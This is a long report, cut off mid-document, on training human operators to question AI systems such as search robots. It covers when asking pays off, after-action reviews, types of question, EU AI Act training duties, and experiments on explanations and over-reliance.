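- **d** is the chance that the explanation exposes the error, if there is one.
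- **L** is the loss from accepting the error.
- **f** is the chance that the explanation leads the operator to reject a correct output.
- **M** is the loss from rejecting a correct output.
- **c** is the cost of asking.

The first part, p·d·L, is the average loss that asking prevents. The second part is the average loss that asking causes, since an explanation can also lead an operator to abandon a correct answer.

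Suppose a robot reports that a room is clear, and we measure every cost in minutes of delay to the rescue. Accepting a wrong report costs 100 minutes, searching a clear room again costs 20, and asking costs 2. An explanation exposes 60% of errors and leads the operator to reject 5% of correct reports. If the report has a 10% chance of being wrong, the left side is:

0.10 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.90 × 0.05 × 20 = 6.0 − 0.9 = 5.1

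This is more than 2, so the operator should ask. If the chance of an error is only 2%, the left side is 1.2 − 0.98 = 0.22, and the operator should accept the report without asking.

Rearranging the rule gives the chance of an error above which asking is worthwhile:

p > (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

In this example, the threshold is 3/61, or about 4.9%. The table shows how it moves when one of the other figures changes.

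| Change to the example | Ask if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Asking costs 1 minute instead of 2 | 3.3% |
| Explanations expose 80% of errors instead of 60% | 3.7% |
| Explanations expose 20% of errors instead of 60% | 14.3% |
| Operators reject 15% of correct reports after an explanation instead of 5% | 7.9% |

Training could change c by making operators quicker, d by teaching them to ask more revealing questions and check the replies, and f by teaching them not to treat every odd-sounding reason as a mistake. The task largely determines L and M, though operators could reduce M by trying a quicker response to a doubtful report first, such as replaying the video before they send the robot back.

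Operators also have to judge p, which varies from one report to the next. Suppose that in one mission, 20 reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong and another 80 each have a 2% chance. Compared with never asking, an operator who questions only the 20 riskier reports saves 62 minutes on average. One who questions all 100 loses about 80 minutes, because questioning the safer reports takes more time than it saves. A course that only taught operators to ask more often could therefore leave the team worse off.

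To tell the riskier reports apart, operators need to know which signs go with errors. Suppose 2% of all reports are wrong, and the robot leaves the room unusually quickly before half of the wrong reports but only 8% of the correct ones. After a quick exit, the chance that the report is wrong is:

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.08) = 0.01 / 0.0884 ≈ 11%

This one sign takes the report from well below the threshold to well above it. Trainers could look for such signs in records of past errors and build them into practice missions. Disagreement with the system is another sign, but operators can't rely on it alone because they may make the same mistake as the system.

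The rule leaves some things out. An explanation can improve an operator's mental model and help with later decisions, which makes asking more valuable early in training. An operator who was about to reject an output has a different reason to ask, since the explanation might stop them from rejecting a correct answer. Another check, such as looking at the video, may also take less effort than asking. Nobody can do this arithmetic while a robot is moving, so the rule is more useful to a trainer deciding what to teach than to an operator at work.

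### Before, during or after the task

How much a question disrupts an operator's work depends heavily on when they ask it. The National Academies committee expects live displays to guide urgent decisions and thinks people generally can't absorb long explanations when their workload is high. Long explanations belong in quieter periods, such as before operators decide on a recommended plan or in a review afterwards.

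The committee also describes a disagreement about how much operators can take in during a mission. Some researchers argue that AI systems that keep learning will need better real-time displays, because operators' mental models will quickly go out of date. Others think operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate the AI, so they will have to learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The committee leaves this question open, along with whether a system should provide such information continuously, in sequence or on request.

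The right time to ask for an explanation probably depends on what the operator will do with the answer. In *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), a designer describes a tool that predicts late deliveries. If the weather is causing the delay, the user can't do much about it, but if the cause is something small, a quick call might fix it. The cause is worth asking for immediately because it determines what the user does next. Operators could learn to ask themselves whether any likely answer would change what they do in the next few minutes, and to save the question for later if not.

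From interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, Liao and colleagues also identified moments when users particularly want explanations: when they start using a system, when they are about to rely on it or delegate work to it, and when it produces an abnormal result, breaks down, or changes. According to the National Academies, developers can update a system remotely with little notice to the operator, who may then work from an outdated mental model. Before the first mission after an update, a sensible question is "What has changed since the last version?"

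### Could the system explain first?

A designer could remove most of the burden of asking by having the system explain itself unprompted. Chiou and colleagues recommend that robots work out when an explanation might be needed and provide it, while still letting operators request more. This would also help operators who don't realise they are missing something.

Unrequested explanations still take time to read. In the example above, explaining a report that has a 2% chance of being wrong prevents an average loss of only 0.22 minutes, or about 13 seconds. If the explanation takes longer than that to read, the operator is better off without it. Chiou and colleagues expected that a robot that always explained might overload people with messages to monitor and filter, or make them so passive that they failed to notice when they needed to ask for more.

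It is also hard to predict which explanations people will want. Chiou and colleagues describe an explanation as a reply to something the listener already thinks, so a robot that explains in advance has to guess what that is. They suggest designers would need good evidence that many people interpret a situation the same way. Practice missions could supply some of that evidence. If most trainees ask why the robot passed a particular door, the designer could have the robot explain this automatically, and the trainer could drop the question from the course.

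Operators would still have some questions to ask. A robot can announce that it has left its planned route, because it can compare its route with the plan, but it can't announce a mistake it hasn't detected. An operator's question could be most valuable in these cases, so training should probably concentrate on them and leave the system to announce routine changes of plan.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, similarly concludes that cues about what an AI is doing should help people rely on it appropriately without adding to their workload. This is a reason to be wary of a robot that explains everything, though it doesn't settle who should start the conversation.

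### Reviewing the AI's decisions afterwards

Questions asked after a mission don't distract anyone from the task. The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from what had just happened. Researchers at Oregon State University later adapted it for judging AI systems and called it After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). They had noticed that people studying an AI agent also put effort into working out how to study it, and hoped a fixed procedure would spare them that work.

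AAR/AI has seven steps. At its centre is a short loop that the reviewer repeats for each decision they want to examine:

1. What was supposed to happen?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why did it happen?
4. What should change?

The order is useful for training because the reviewer states an expectation before asking for a reason. The first two answers supply the two halves of a contrastive question. An operator who writes "The robot was supposed to search the boiler room" and then "It went to the store" can combine them to ask "Why did you go to the store instead of the boiler room?"

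Dodge, Khanna and colleagues tested the procedure in two studies. Participants said it helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. Some also received explanations based on the agent's own model of what would happen next, and used them to show that its predictions were false.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues provide better evidence in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, which compared people who used the procedure with people who didn't. Those who used it found significantly more of the faults in the AI's reasoning, and a larger share of the faults they reported were real. The second result matters because someone could find every fault by calling every decision a fault. But participants had the procedure in front of them while they worked, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would ask better questions without it on a later mission.

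The procedure also suits other kinds of AI. In *How Far Are We?* (2023), software engineering students used an adapted version to assess ChatGPT's faults.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for reviews in which the operator can question the AI directly. A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft. The agent can gather materials but cannot place blocks, so neither can easily succeed alone. Afterwards, the person can replay the mission from both points of view and type questions into a chat. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, answers them using a log of the agent's observations and actions and a written description of how the agent makes decisions.

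Gu and colleagues present the tool and the Minecraft task as research aids, not as a tested training course. They mention another study in which a language model explained a robot's logs clearly but not always accurately, so reviewers should check the chat's answers against the recording.

Their account of military reviews also suggests a way to make questions more precise. Reviewers usually classify an error as one of perception, decision-making or execution. If a robot passes a door, it may have failed to detect the door, detected it and chosen another room, or tried to go in and failed. To check these possibilities in turn, an operator could ask "What did you detect at the boiler room door?", "Why did you choose the store instead?" and "Did you try to open the door?" All three questions help to find the cause, though only one contains the word "why".

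A trainer might also include a few unsurprising decisions in each review. Operators who examine only the surprising ones could miss errors that looked normal at the time, and would have little idea how often the system is wrong when nothing seems unusual.

### Which questions to teach

Chiou and colleagues counted "why" questions because those suited their robot's changes of plan, but an operator may need other kinds of question. The best-known list is the XAI Question Bank (XAI means "explainable AI"), which Liao and colleagues created to help designers learn what users need to know. They started with questions that existing explanation methods could answer and used them as prompts in interviews at IBM. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank's nine categories. The researchers used 24 of the others to extend the bank and set aside 22 that did not apply to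 AI products in general.

The table applies the categories to the search robot. The sample questions are invented, and most of the suggested timings are based on the argument above, not on a test. But Liao and colleagues found that questions about input and output tend to come up early in a system's use.

| Category | Sample question for the robot | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What kinds of building did your training data include? | Before the mission |
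| Output | What do you mean by "clear"? | Before the mission |
| Performance | How often do you miss people in smoke? | Before the mission |
| How | How do you choose the next room? | Before the mission |
| Why | Why did you leave the planned route? | During, if the answer affects the next step |
| Why not | Why didn't you use the second entrance? | During, if the answer affects the next step |
| What if | What would you do if this corridor flooded? | Before the mission or in a quiet period |
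| How to be that | What would have made you report this room as "partly searched"? | When a report looks doubtful, or afterwards |
| How to still be this | How much thicker could the smoke get before you changed your report? | When a report looks doubtful, or afterwards |

In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) watched 12 art historians use an AI system to search for images and recorded what they wanted explained, without prompting them to ask. The researchers added 11 questions to the bank, including "What does this UI element do?", "How have updates affected the system?" and "Does the system learn specifically from my interaction?" They also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart, such as "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Memorising the whole bank would probably confuse operators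 too, and a handful of questions chosen for the job would be easier to remember.

"Why" may not belong at the top of that list. The 100 people who supplied the questions in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each one. "Why" questions made up 9.8% of the total and had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. The highest ratings went to questions about potential problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" and "How do you detect and correct mistakes during folding?" These made up only 6.1% of the total.

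These people had watched short videos or read descriptions of household robots and never received an answer, so their ratings show only what they thought would be useful. Their preference still makes sense for operators, because someone who already knows how a robot handles a blocked door may not need to ask about it during a mission.

What people asked also varied with their experience. A larger share of novices' questions were about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or the state of the room, while people with more experience of robots were more likely to ask how it made decisions or would deal with difficulties. A course could introduce beginners to the second kind of question earlier. But the difference doesn't prove that experience taught people to ask such questions, because people who seek out robots may have been more curious about how robots work from the start.

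*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) pairs common questions with the user's goal in asking them. People ask "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" to avoid mistakes, and "Why didn't it do z?" to satisfy their curiosity about a particular decision. Trainers could use these pairs in reverse by having operators state their goal before they choose a question.

Training should cover only questions that the system can answer. Each type of question needs a different kind of explanation. A list of the factors that contributed most to a prediction can answer "Why?", but to answer "How to be that?" the system must work out what would have changed the result. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) includes a guide that matches question types to techniques. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) provides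 a form for recording whether a system can answer factual, "why" and hypothetical questions. The guide is mainly for designers, but a trainer could use either document to find out what the system can explain before planning the course.

### From "Are you sure?" to a useful question

Suppose the search robot enters the boiler room through the second entrance, leaves after ten seconds and reports "Boiler room clear." The operator had expected the search to take longer and types "Are you sure?" The robot replies "Yes, boiler room clear." The operator has spent time on the question and learned nothing, because they did not tell the robot what seemed wrong.

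"Why did you report it clear?" is only slightly better. The robot replies that its scan detected no people. That may be true, but the operator still doesn't know how much of the room the robot scanned.

The operator then works out what caused the doubt and includes it in the question: "Why did you report the room as clear instead of partly searched, when you were inside for only ten seconds?" The robot replies that it scanned everything visible from the entrance and found nobody. The operator now has a reason for concern, because a person could be lying behind the boilers.

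The operator next asks for something that can be checked: "Which parts of the room could your camera not see?" The robot names the corner behind the second boiler. The operator replays the video, confirms that the camera never showed that corner, marks the room as partly searched and sends the robot back.

Once there is time, the operator also asks, "What would have made you report it as partly searched?" The robot replies that it uses that label only when something blocks the door. This reveals a problem with every room the robot has scanned from the doorway, so the operator reviews the earlier reports too.

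The useful question named the report, the alternative the operator had expected and the observation that prompted the doubt. Few people include all three without training. Only 28% of the "why" questions in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* stated an alternative. A question with all three takes longer to type than "Are you sure?", but it should raise the chance of exposing an error (d in the rule above). In an emergency, the operator could skip the earlier attempts and go straight to "Which parts could your camera not see?"

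### Following up on the answer

In this example, asking what the camera couldn't see produced a claim that the operator could compare with the video, while asking what would have changed the report revealed a general rule. An operator can also ask what the robot will do next and see whether it does it. This is weaker evidence, since a robot can predict its own movements correctly and still be wrong about what is in a room.

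Operators can also ask about the quality of the information behind an answer. The National Academies list sources of doubt including missing data, unreliable sensors, conflicting readings and outdated information. Operators can check for these with short questions, such as "When did you last scan that room?" or "Do your camera and heat sensor agree?"

Operators also need to recognise what an explanation leaves out. *Explanation Navigator* reports that the nine people interviewed generally understood what an explanation showed. When they needed something it did not show, they often made a plausible assumption without realising it. For example, someone who sees that a factor lowered an applicant's score may conclude that the applicant should increase it, although the explanation does not cover what to change.

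Asking for more explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes. In a later experiment with 316 people, the researchers tested a chat system that also showed users what the first explanation could not establish, and why. This significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The system identified these limits for users, but a trainer could teach operators to identify them by having them finish the sentence "This answer does not tell me whether…" after each reply. In the boiler room, the operator might write "…anyone is behind the boilers", which leads directly to the next question.

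Even a good follow-up question has limits, especially with a language model, which can give a convincing but false account of its own reasoning. Questions that lead to outside evidence are safer than questions that only produce more explanation. Operators should also stop asking once another answer is unlikely to change their decision, and then act on what they have or check it by other means.

### What researchers have tested

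No experiment has tested a course that combines all of this, and the evidence for the separate parts is uneven.

| Element | Evidence so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a conversation with a question | Chiou and colleagues: operators asked more questions but no more "why" questions | Explicit instruction and practice with unexpected events |
| Deciding when to ask | The Help Tutor: students read hints more carefully but learned no more geometry | Training operators to weigh cost and risk |
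| Checking AI answers and following up | Clerc and colleagues: pupils asked more follow-up questions after a workshop | Whether operators do the same under time pressure |
| Structured review after a task | Khanna and colleagues: people found more AI faults with the procedure in front of them | Whether it improves questions on later missions |
| Recognising what an explanation leaves out | *Explanation Navigator*: people did better when the system pointed it out | Whether people can learn to do it themselves |
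| Using a list of question types | Liao and colleagues: designers used it to describe what users ask | Teaching it to operators |
| Stating the expected alternative | No training experiment among those described here | Whether operators get better answers as a result |

A trainer with little time could reasonably start with structured reviews. Some direct evidence supports them, they don't interrupt the mission, and they give operators practice in stating what they expected. The other elements take little enough effort that the trainer could try them too.

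### What the rules require

European law requires some training for people who oversee AI, but does not specifically require organisations to teach them to ask for explanations. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take steps to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions, Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

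Under Article 14, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Practice in asking for explanations could help with most of this. Article 26's mention of authority also matters, because the triage experts saw little point in questioning an agent they could not overrule.

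Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. It also proposed replacing the literacy duty on organisations with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Anyone designing a course to comply with the Act should check the current text and dates first.

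In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper with guidance on machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under this guidance, which is not binding, developers should let users request further details of an explanation, and should time explanations according to the urgency of the situation and what the user needs. The paper treats requests for explanations as a normal part of using the system, so pilots and controllers would need to know how and when to make them. The agency began consulting on more detailed AI specifications in November 2025.

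## Do requested explanations improve understanding and team performance?

Teaching operators to ask good questions is worthwhile only if the answers help them. Whether the answers help depends on which outcome researchers measure, and studies often mix four: satisfaction with the explanation, understanding of the system, calibrated reliance and team performance.

Any of these outcomes can improve without the others. For example, a clear and friendly explanation of a false report could please operators but lead them to rely on the report when they shouldn't. Good studies therefore measure the outcomes separately. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) separately measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a spaceflight simulator.

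Most experiments have tested explanations that people did not request, so their results may not hold for operators who ask for them.

### Agents that gave their reasons unasked

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022) studied teams of one person and two software agents who could hand tasks to one another. In one simulation, the team checked a damaged ship for fires, leaks, injured people and faulty equipment. Everyone could repair any fault, but an unskilled team member took much longer. In the other, the team rescued victims from collapsed buildings. Only the person could treat victims, and only the agents could clear rubble.

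When an agent refuses a task without giving a reason, the person can't tell whether it lacks the skill, is too busy or is too far away. The researchers therefore had some agents automatically explain their requests and replies. Each of the 36 people in the analysis did two simulations, one with agents that explained and one with agents that didn't.

Afterwards, participants predicted what the agents would do in new situations, such as whether one would accept a task from the other. They scored an average of 0.74 out of 1 after working with agents that gave explanations and 0.59 after working with agents that didn't (p = 0.030). With explanations, they also gave an average of 7.67 valid reasons for handing over or accepting tasks, compared with 4.67 without. They were about equally certain of their predictions in both cases, so people who had received no explanations don't seem to have realised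 how much they didn't understand.

The teams did no better, although the published results measure this only through questionnaires. Participants rated the collaboration as equally smooth with both kinds of agent. The results for mental effort are contradictory. The paper's table gives a significant difference (p = 0.012), but its text describes the same difference as a non-significant trend towards less effort with explanations. Schadd and colleagues say they also logged objective performance measures during the task, but they published no comparison of how quickly the human teams finished or how many tasks they completed.

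### How understanding can improve without better results

One likely reason is that the explanations did not significantly improve the skills the team most needed, which were choosing the best agent for a task (p = 0.223) and choosing the best task for an agent (p = 0.824). They did help participants predict when an agent would request or accept a task.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that knowing who is good at what helps a team finish much sooner. Teams of five software agents, with no people involved, searched the ship 100 times under each set of conditions. When the agents knew one another's skills and handed repairs to whoever was better at them, they finished 46% sooner in the easy version and 43% sooner in the difficult one. When they also considered distance and workload before accepting a task, the savings were smaller, at 42% and 34%. In the human experiment, explanations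 drew attention to workload, which participants mentioned about twice as often after working with agents that explained, so they may have learned most about the factor that was least useful for finishing quickly.

Explanations can help an operator understand their teammates better and still slow the team down, if they change too few decisions to make up for the time spent reading them. Suppose a mission involves 20 decisions about who should do a repair, and the operator would get 16 right without help. With explanations, they get 17 right, which saves 40 seconds. But reading 20 explanations at three seconds each takes 60 seconds, so the team finishes 20 seconds later. Over a longer series of missions, the same knowledge could save many times the 60 seconds spent reading.

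Participants could also see the agents at work throughout the task, so they could learn a good deal by watching. Operators who can't see the agents might benefit more from explanations.

### Free questions to a hidden expert

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 120 students and staff at a university could ask whatever questions they liked. They saw explanations of how image-recognition programs had classified pictures. Half saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the program. The other half saw explanations from LIME, which outlines the most influential parts.

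To test understanding, the researchers showed participants five pictures. Three programs had given each picture the same classification, so participants had to use the programs' explanations to choose which one would be most accurate on new pictures. If one program had identified a Siamese cat from its head and body and another had relied partly on the background, the first was the better choice.

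Half the participants then discussed an example explanation in a text chat with what they believed was an AI system. A human expert actually wrote the answers, as in the search-and-rescue study. The other half spent 15 minutes rereading the material about the explanation. Everyone then retook the same test.

| Explanation method and activity | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Self-rated understanding before (out of 7) | Self-rated understanding after (out of 7) |
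|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| LIME, rereading | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |

With both methods, people who could ask questions improved by about 12 percentage points more than those who reread the material. This is the most direct evidence here that requested explanations can improve understanding. The gain equals a little over half a question on a five-question test. People with LIME explanations still chose wrongly nearly half the time after the conversation.

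People were poor judges of their own understanding. Before the conversation, the LIME and Grad-CAM groups rated their understanding almost equally, though the Grad-CAM group made more than twice as many correct choices. A researcher who had only asked people how well they understood would have missed this difference.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from asking. The experts' answers contained information that was not in the written material, so people might have learned as much by reading a transcript of someone else's conversation. Zhang and colleagues did not include a group that only read transcripts.

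The researchers also chose pictures for which the more accurate programs had more sensible explanations, so anyone who understood the explanations could find the right answer. That isn't always possible with a real system. Trust in the explanation method rose by almost 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after the conversations, but the researchers did not test whether people would also trust bad explanations more.

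### Questions to a loan adviser

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* did include wrong advice, as the AI was right 70% of the time. The experiment had 306 participants in five groups, one of which was the 61 people described earlier who questioned a language-model assistant about loan applications. Each participant assessed ten applicants using facts such as income and credit history. For each applicant, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their decision.

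One group saw the recommendation with no explanation. A second could open explanations on a dashboard, and a third could request them by pressing buttons in a chat. A fourth used a similar chat that also compared the AI's reasons with the three facts the person had considered most important. The fifth could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4.

Participants chose which explanations to see, but they had to open at least two kinds for each applicant before moving on. They learned of this requirement only if they tried to move on too soon. The experiment therefore tests explanations that people selected, rather than ones they requested only when they felt a need.

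The published averages make it possible to calculate how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. A final decision is correct when the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Since 30% of the advice was wrong, it follows that:

wrong advice accepted, as a share of all decisions = (agreement with the AI − accuracy + 0.30) / 2

People with the language-model assistant agreed with the AI in 89% of decisions and were correct in 63%. The AI was wrong in 30% of decisions, so the share of decisions in which people accepted a wrong recommendation was (0.89 − 0.63 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.28. They therefore accepted about 93% of the wrong recommendations (0.28 / 0.30). Both acceptance columns in the table come from this calculation, and rounding could shift them by up to two points.

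| Explanations available | Correct decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 70% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 90% | 87% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Chat with buttons and the person's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 26% | 45 minutes |
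| Chat with a language model | 63% | 87% | 93% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Every group with explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group without them, and was significantly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The figures for keeping a correct answer are rough because the AI was wrong in only three of the ten cases, so each person had at most three chances to do so.

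The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.059). All five groups did worse than the AI alone would have, including people who spent about an hour on the task with the language-model assistant.

People who used the button-based chats did not report significantly better understanding than people who used the dashboard, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface improved it. The researchers also compared the facts that people considered most important with those that had influenced the AI most. On this measure, people with the language-model assistant did significantly worse than every other group that received explanations.

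### Why asking made people too willing to agree

The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In their data, people who felt they understood the AI, found the explanations useful or trusted the system more also tended to rely on it too much. Fluent replies from a language model may have strengthened their sense of understanding.

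The explanations also mostly gave reasons for the AI's answer. A list of the facts that counted in an applicant's favour can describe the AI's calculation accurately even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. Participants had no bank records or references to check, so a plausible reason could easily outweigh their own doubts. The search robot's operator, by contrast, can compare the robot's reasons with the video.

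Tiredness may have contributed too. The language-model group took almost three times as long as the group without explanations, and some people may have accepted the AI's advice just to finish. The experiment can't separate this effect from the persuasiveness of the replies.

The rule in the previous section was for operators about to accept the system's output, so it does not cover this risk. The people assessing loan applicants often lost accuracy when they had rightly disagreed with the AI and an explanation led them to change their minds. Asking for more reasons can therefore be worse than not asking when an operator has a sound objection.

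Having operators write down their own answer before they ask may not prevent this, because many participants in this experiment committed to an answer first and still abandoned it. The chat that reminded people of their own reasons did not significantly improve reliance either. Training would probably have to teach people what kind of evidence should change their minds. For example, an operator who thinks a room is only partly searched could decide to change that judgement only if the robot identifies footage of the missing corner.

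The chat system in *Explanation Navigator* that pointed out what an explanation could not establish is more promising. Recognising unsupported conclusions directly addresses the illusion of understanding, though it is not the same as rejecting wrong advice.

### What earlier studies found when they showed explanations

Researchers had seen the same pattern with explanations that appeared automatically. Before 2021, many studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is this much more accurate, anything that makes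 people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they don't understand its advice.

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. In their main experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI gave its recommendation and confidence, and for some participants it also highlighted words that influenced the recommendation or gave a written justification. These explanations appeared automatically, without participants having to ask for them.

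In every condition, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In a pilot study with beer reviews, the researchers also highlighted evidence for both possible answers. This led to less over-reliance than highlighting evidence only for the AI's answer, although people's overall accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers then designed explanations that presented the second answer only when the AI was unsure, but these did not significantly improve accuracy over other explanations. An operator could ask for the opposing case with a question such as "What suggests that this room isn't clear?" This seems a sensible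 habit to teach, but these results only weakly support it.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explanations with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, especially in complex visual tasks. Others found that they slowed people down, required more mental effort or failed to increase trust. More reliance is an improvement only when the advice is right, so the positive results don't necessarily contradict the findings on over-reliance.

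The type of explanation may also matter. In an experiment with 286 people, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several types, including lists of important factors, decision trees, similar past cases and explanations in ordinary language. The results highlight the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which answer questions such as "What would have made you report this room as partly searched?"

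### Explanations when the AI is unsure

The better results come from cases in which people had a particular need for explanations. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words. In the other, it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. The researchers, not the participants, chose which kind of explanation each session provided.

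Everyone did worse when Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed explanations especially helped performance in those cases. That makes sense, because someone who gets a confident and correct diagnosis has little to gain from reading the reasons for it.

Some of the benefit may come from the numbers alone, since the detailed version added both numbers and justifications. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, showing people the AI's confidence helped about as much as showing them both its confidence and an explanation. If the same is true of spacecraft faults, operators may use their time better by asking "How sure are you, and what else could it be?" than by asking "Why?"

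### Experienced controllers and students

Experience could affect how useful an explanation is, because an expert may already know the reason or have a faster way to check the advice. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested this with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. A program proposed course changes to keep aircraft a safe distance apart.

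One display showed only the recommended routes and instructions. The other added a map with safe alternatives in green and dangerous ones in red. The map could show the answers to some contrastive questions, such as whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, before anyone asked them. Controllers saw both displays in random order and did not request the explanations.

The researchers estimated mental workload from electrical activity in the brain and found that it was lower with the explanatory map (p = 0.034). The display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in this measure, and most of the variation came from differences between individuals. Controllers were also slightly more willing to use the system with the map (p = 0.048), but they did not expect the map to improve their work more than the simpler display would (p = 0.620).

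The map's effects did not differ significantly between experts and students. With only 21 people and one scored scenario per display, the study could have missed a sizeable difference, and the interviews suggest there was one. Students generally preferred the map for its clarity, while experts favoured the simpler display and worried that the map would hide important information on a busy screen. Both groups thought such tools would be most useful if controllers could call them up when the workload was high or the situation complex.

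The experts' complaints are hard to reconcile with the lower workload shown by the brain measure. A display can make one isolated problem easier but still hinder a controller who has a whole sector to watch. Cartocci and colleagues report workload and opinions, not whether controllers chose safer routes or rejected bad advice, so the study can't settle the question.

Many interviewees thought detailed explanations were more useful for training and planning than for live traffic, which matches the advice to save long questions for quiet periods. Trainees could study why the program recommended a route and later work with the simpler display, although some controllers feared that relying on the AI too early would shape trainees' own methods.

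### Would the results be different if operators had to ask?

A requested explanation can address a particular doubt, and the operator receives it only when they want it. An automatic explanation may answer a question the operator didn't have. According to Kargarnovin and colleagues, explanations triggered by a specific need, such as low confidence, a complex situation or a high-risk action, work better than continuous ones.

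Comparing operators who ask with those who don't would be misleading, because confused operators may ask more. Separating the effect of asking from the effect of the information requires giving some people an explanation automatically and letting others request the same one. The search-and-rescue experiment came close to this design, and its teams performed about equally well either way. But the robot made no mistakes, so the experiment could not test calibrated reliance. In the loan experiment, people had to open the explanations. It is reasonable to hope that operators who ask only when something looks wrong would resist bad advice better than those people did, but these experiments did not test this.

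### Do better questions lead to better results?

None of the experiments described here establishes that operators who ask better questions get better results. Zhang and colleagues had the most suitable data for testing this, because they recorded 60 free conversations and sorted the 397 questions in them by topic.

| Topic of the question | Number |
|---|---|
| What an explanation method is | 95 |
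| How the explanation method works | 91 |
| Basic ideas in machine learning | 85 |
| What the image-recognition programs can do, and how accurately | 68 |
| Other explanations or other cases | 42 |
| How to read the diagram | 16 |

The researchers did not analyse whether improvement varied with the topics people asked about. Any difference might also have reflected what people already knew about machine learning.

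Their examples do suggest one way a badly informed question can help. Several people thought that Grad-CAM's heat map showed the actual temperature of the animals in the pictures. One asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" The experts had not anticipated this misunderstanding, which a fixed "why" button would not have revealed, and the question gave them a chance to correct it.

More than 60% of the questions were general ones about machine learning, the programs' abilities or what an explanation method is. A short briefing before people start work could answer most of these, leaving them more time for questions about the case in front of them.

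The main analyses in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* compare interfaces, not the questions people asked. The French school workshop is somewhat more relevant because it linked trained pupils' follow-up questions to better answers. But there is no record of what the pupils asked, so trainers can't use the workshop to decide which questions to teach.

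## How far can operators rely on what a language model says about its own reasoning?

A well-chosen question is of little use if the answer is false, and the risk of a false answer depends on the kind of system. A rule-based program such as MYCIN answered "why" from a record of the rules it had tried. A language model normally has no such record. Its input includes the text of the conversation so far, but not the calculations behind its earlier answers. When an operator asks "Why did you do that?", the model generates a new reply. That reply may describe what led to the earlier answer, or it may give the sort of reason people usually give in such cases, which can sound just as plausible.

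Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Operators may see all of this text, a summary or none of it. Most research on faithfulness tests the chain of thought, so it provides only indirect evidence about the explanations models give when operators ask "why" afterward.

### Two routes to 95

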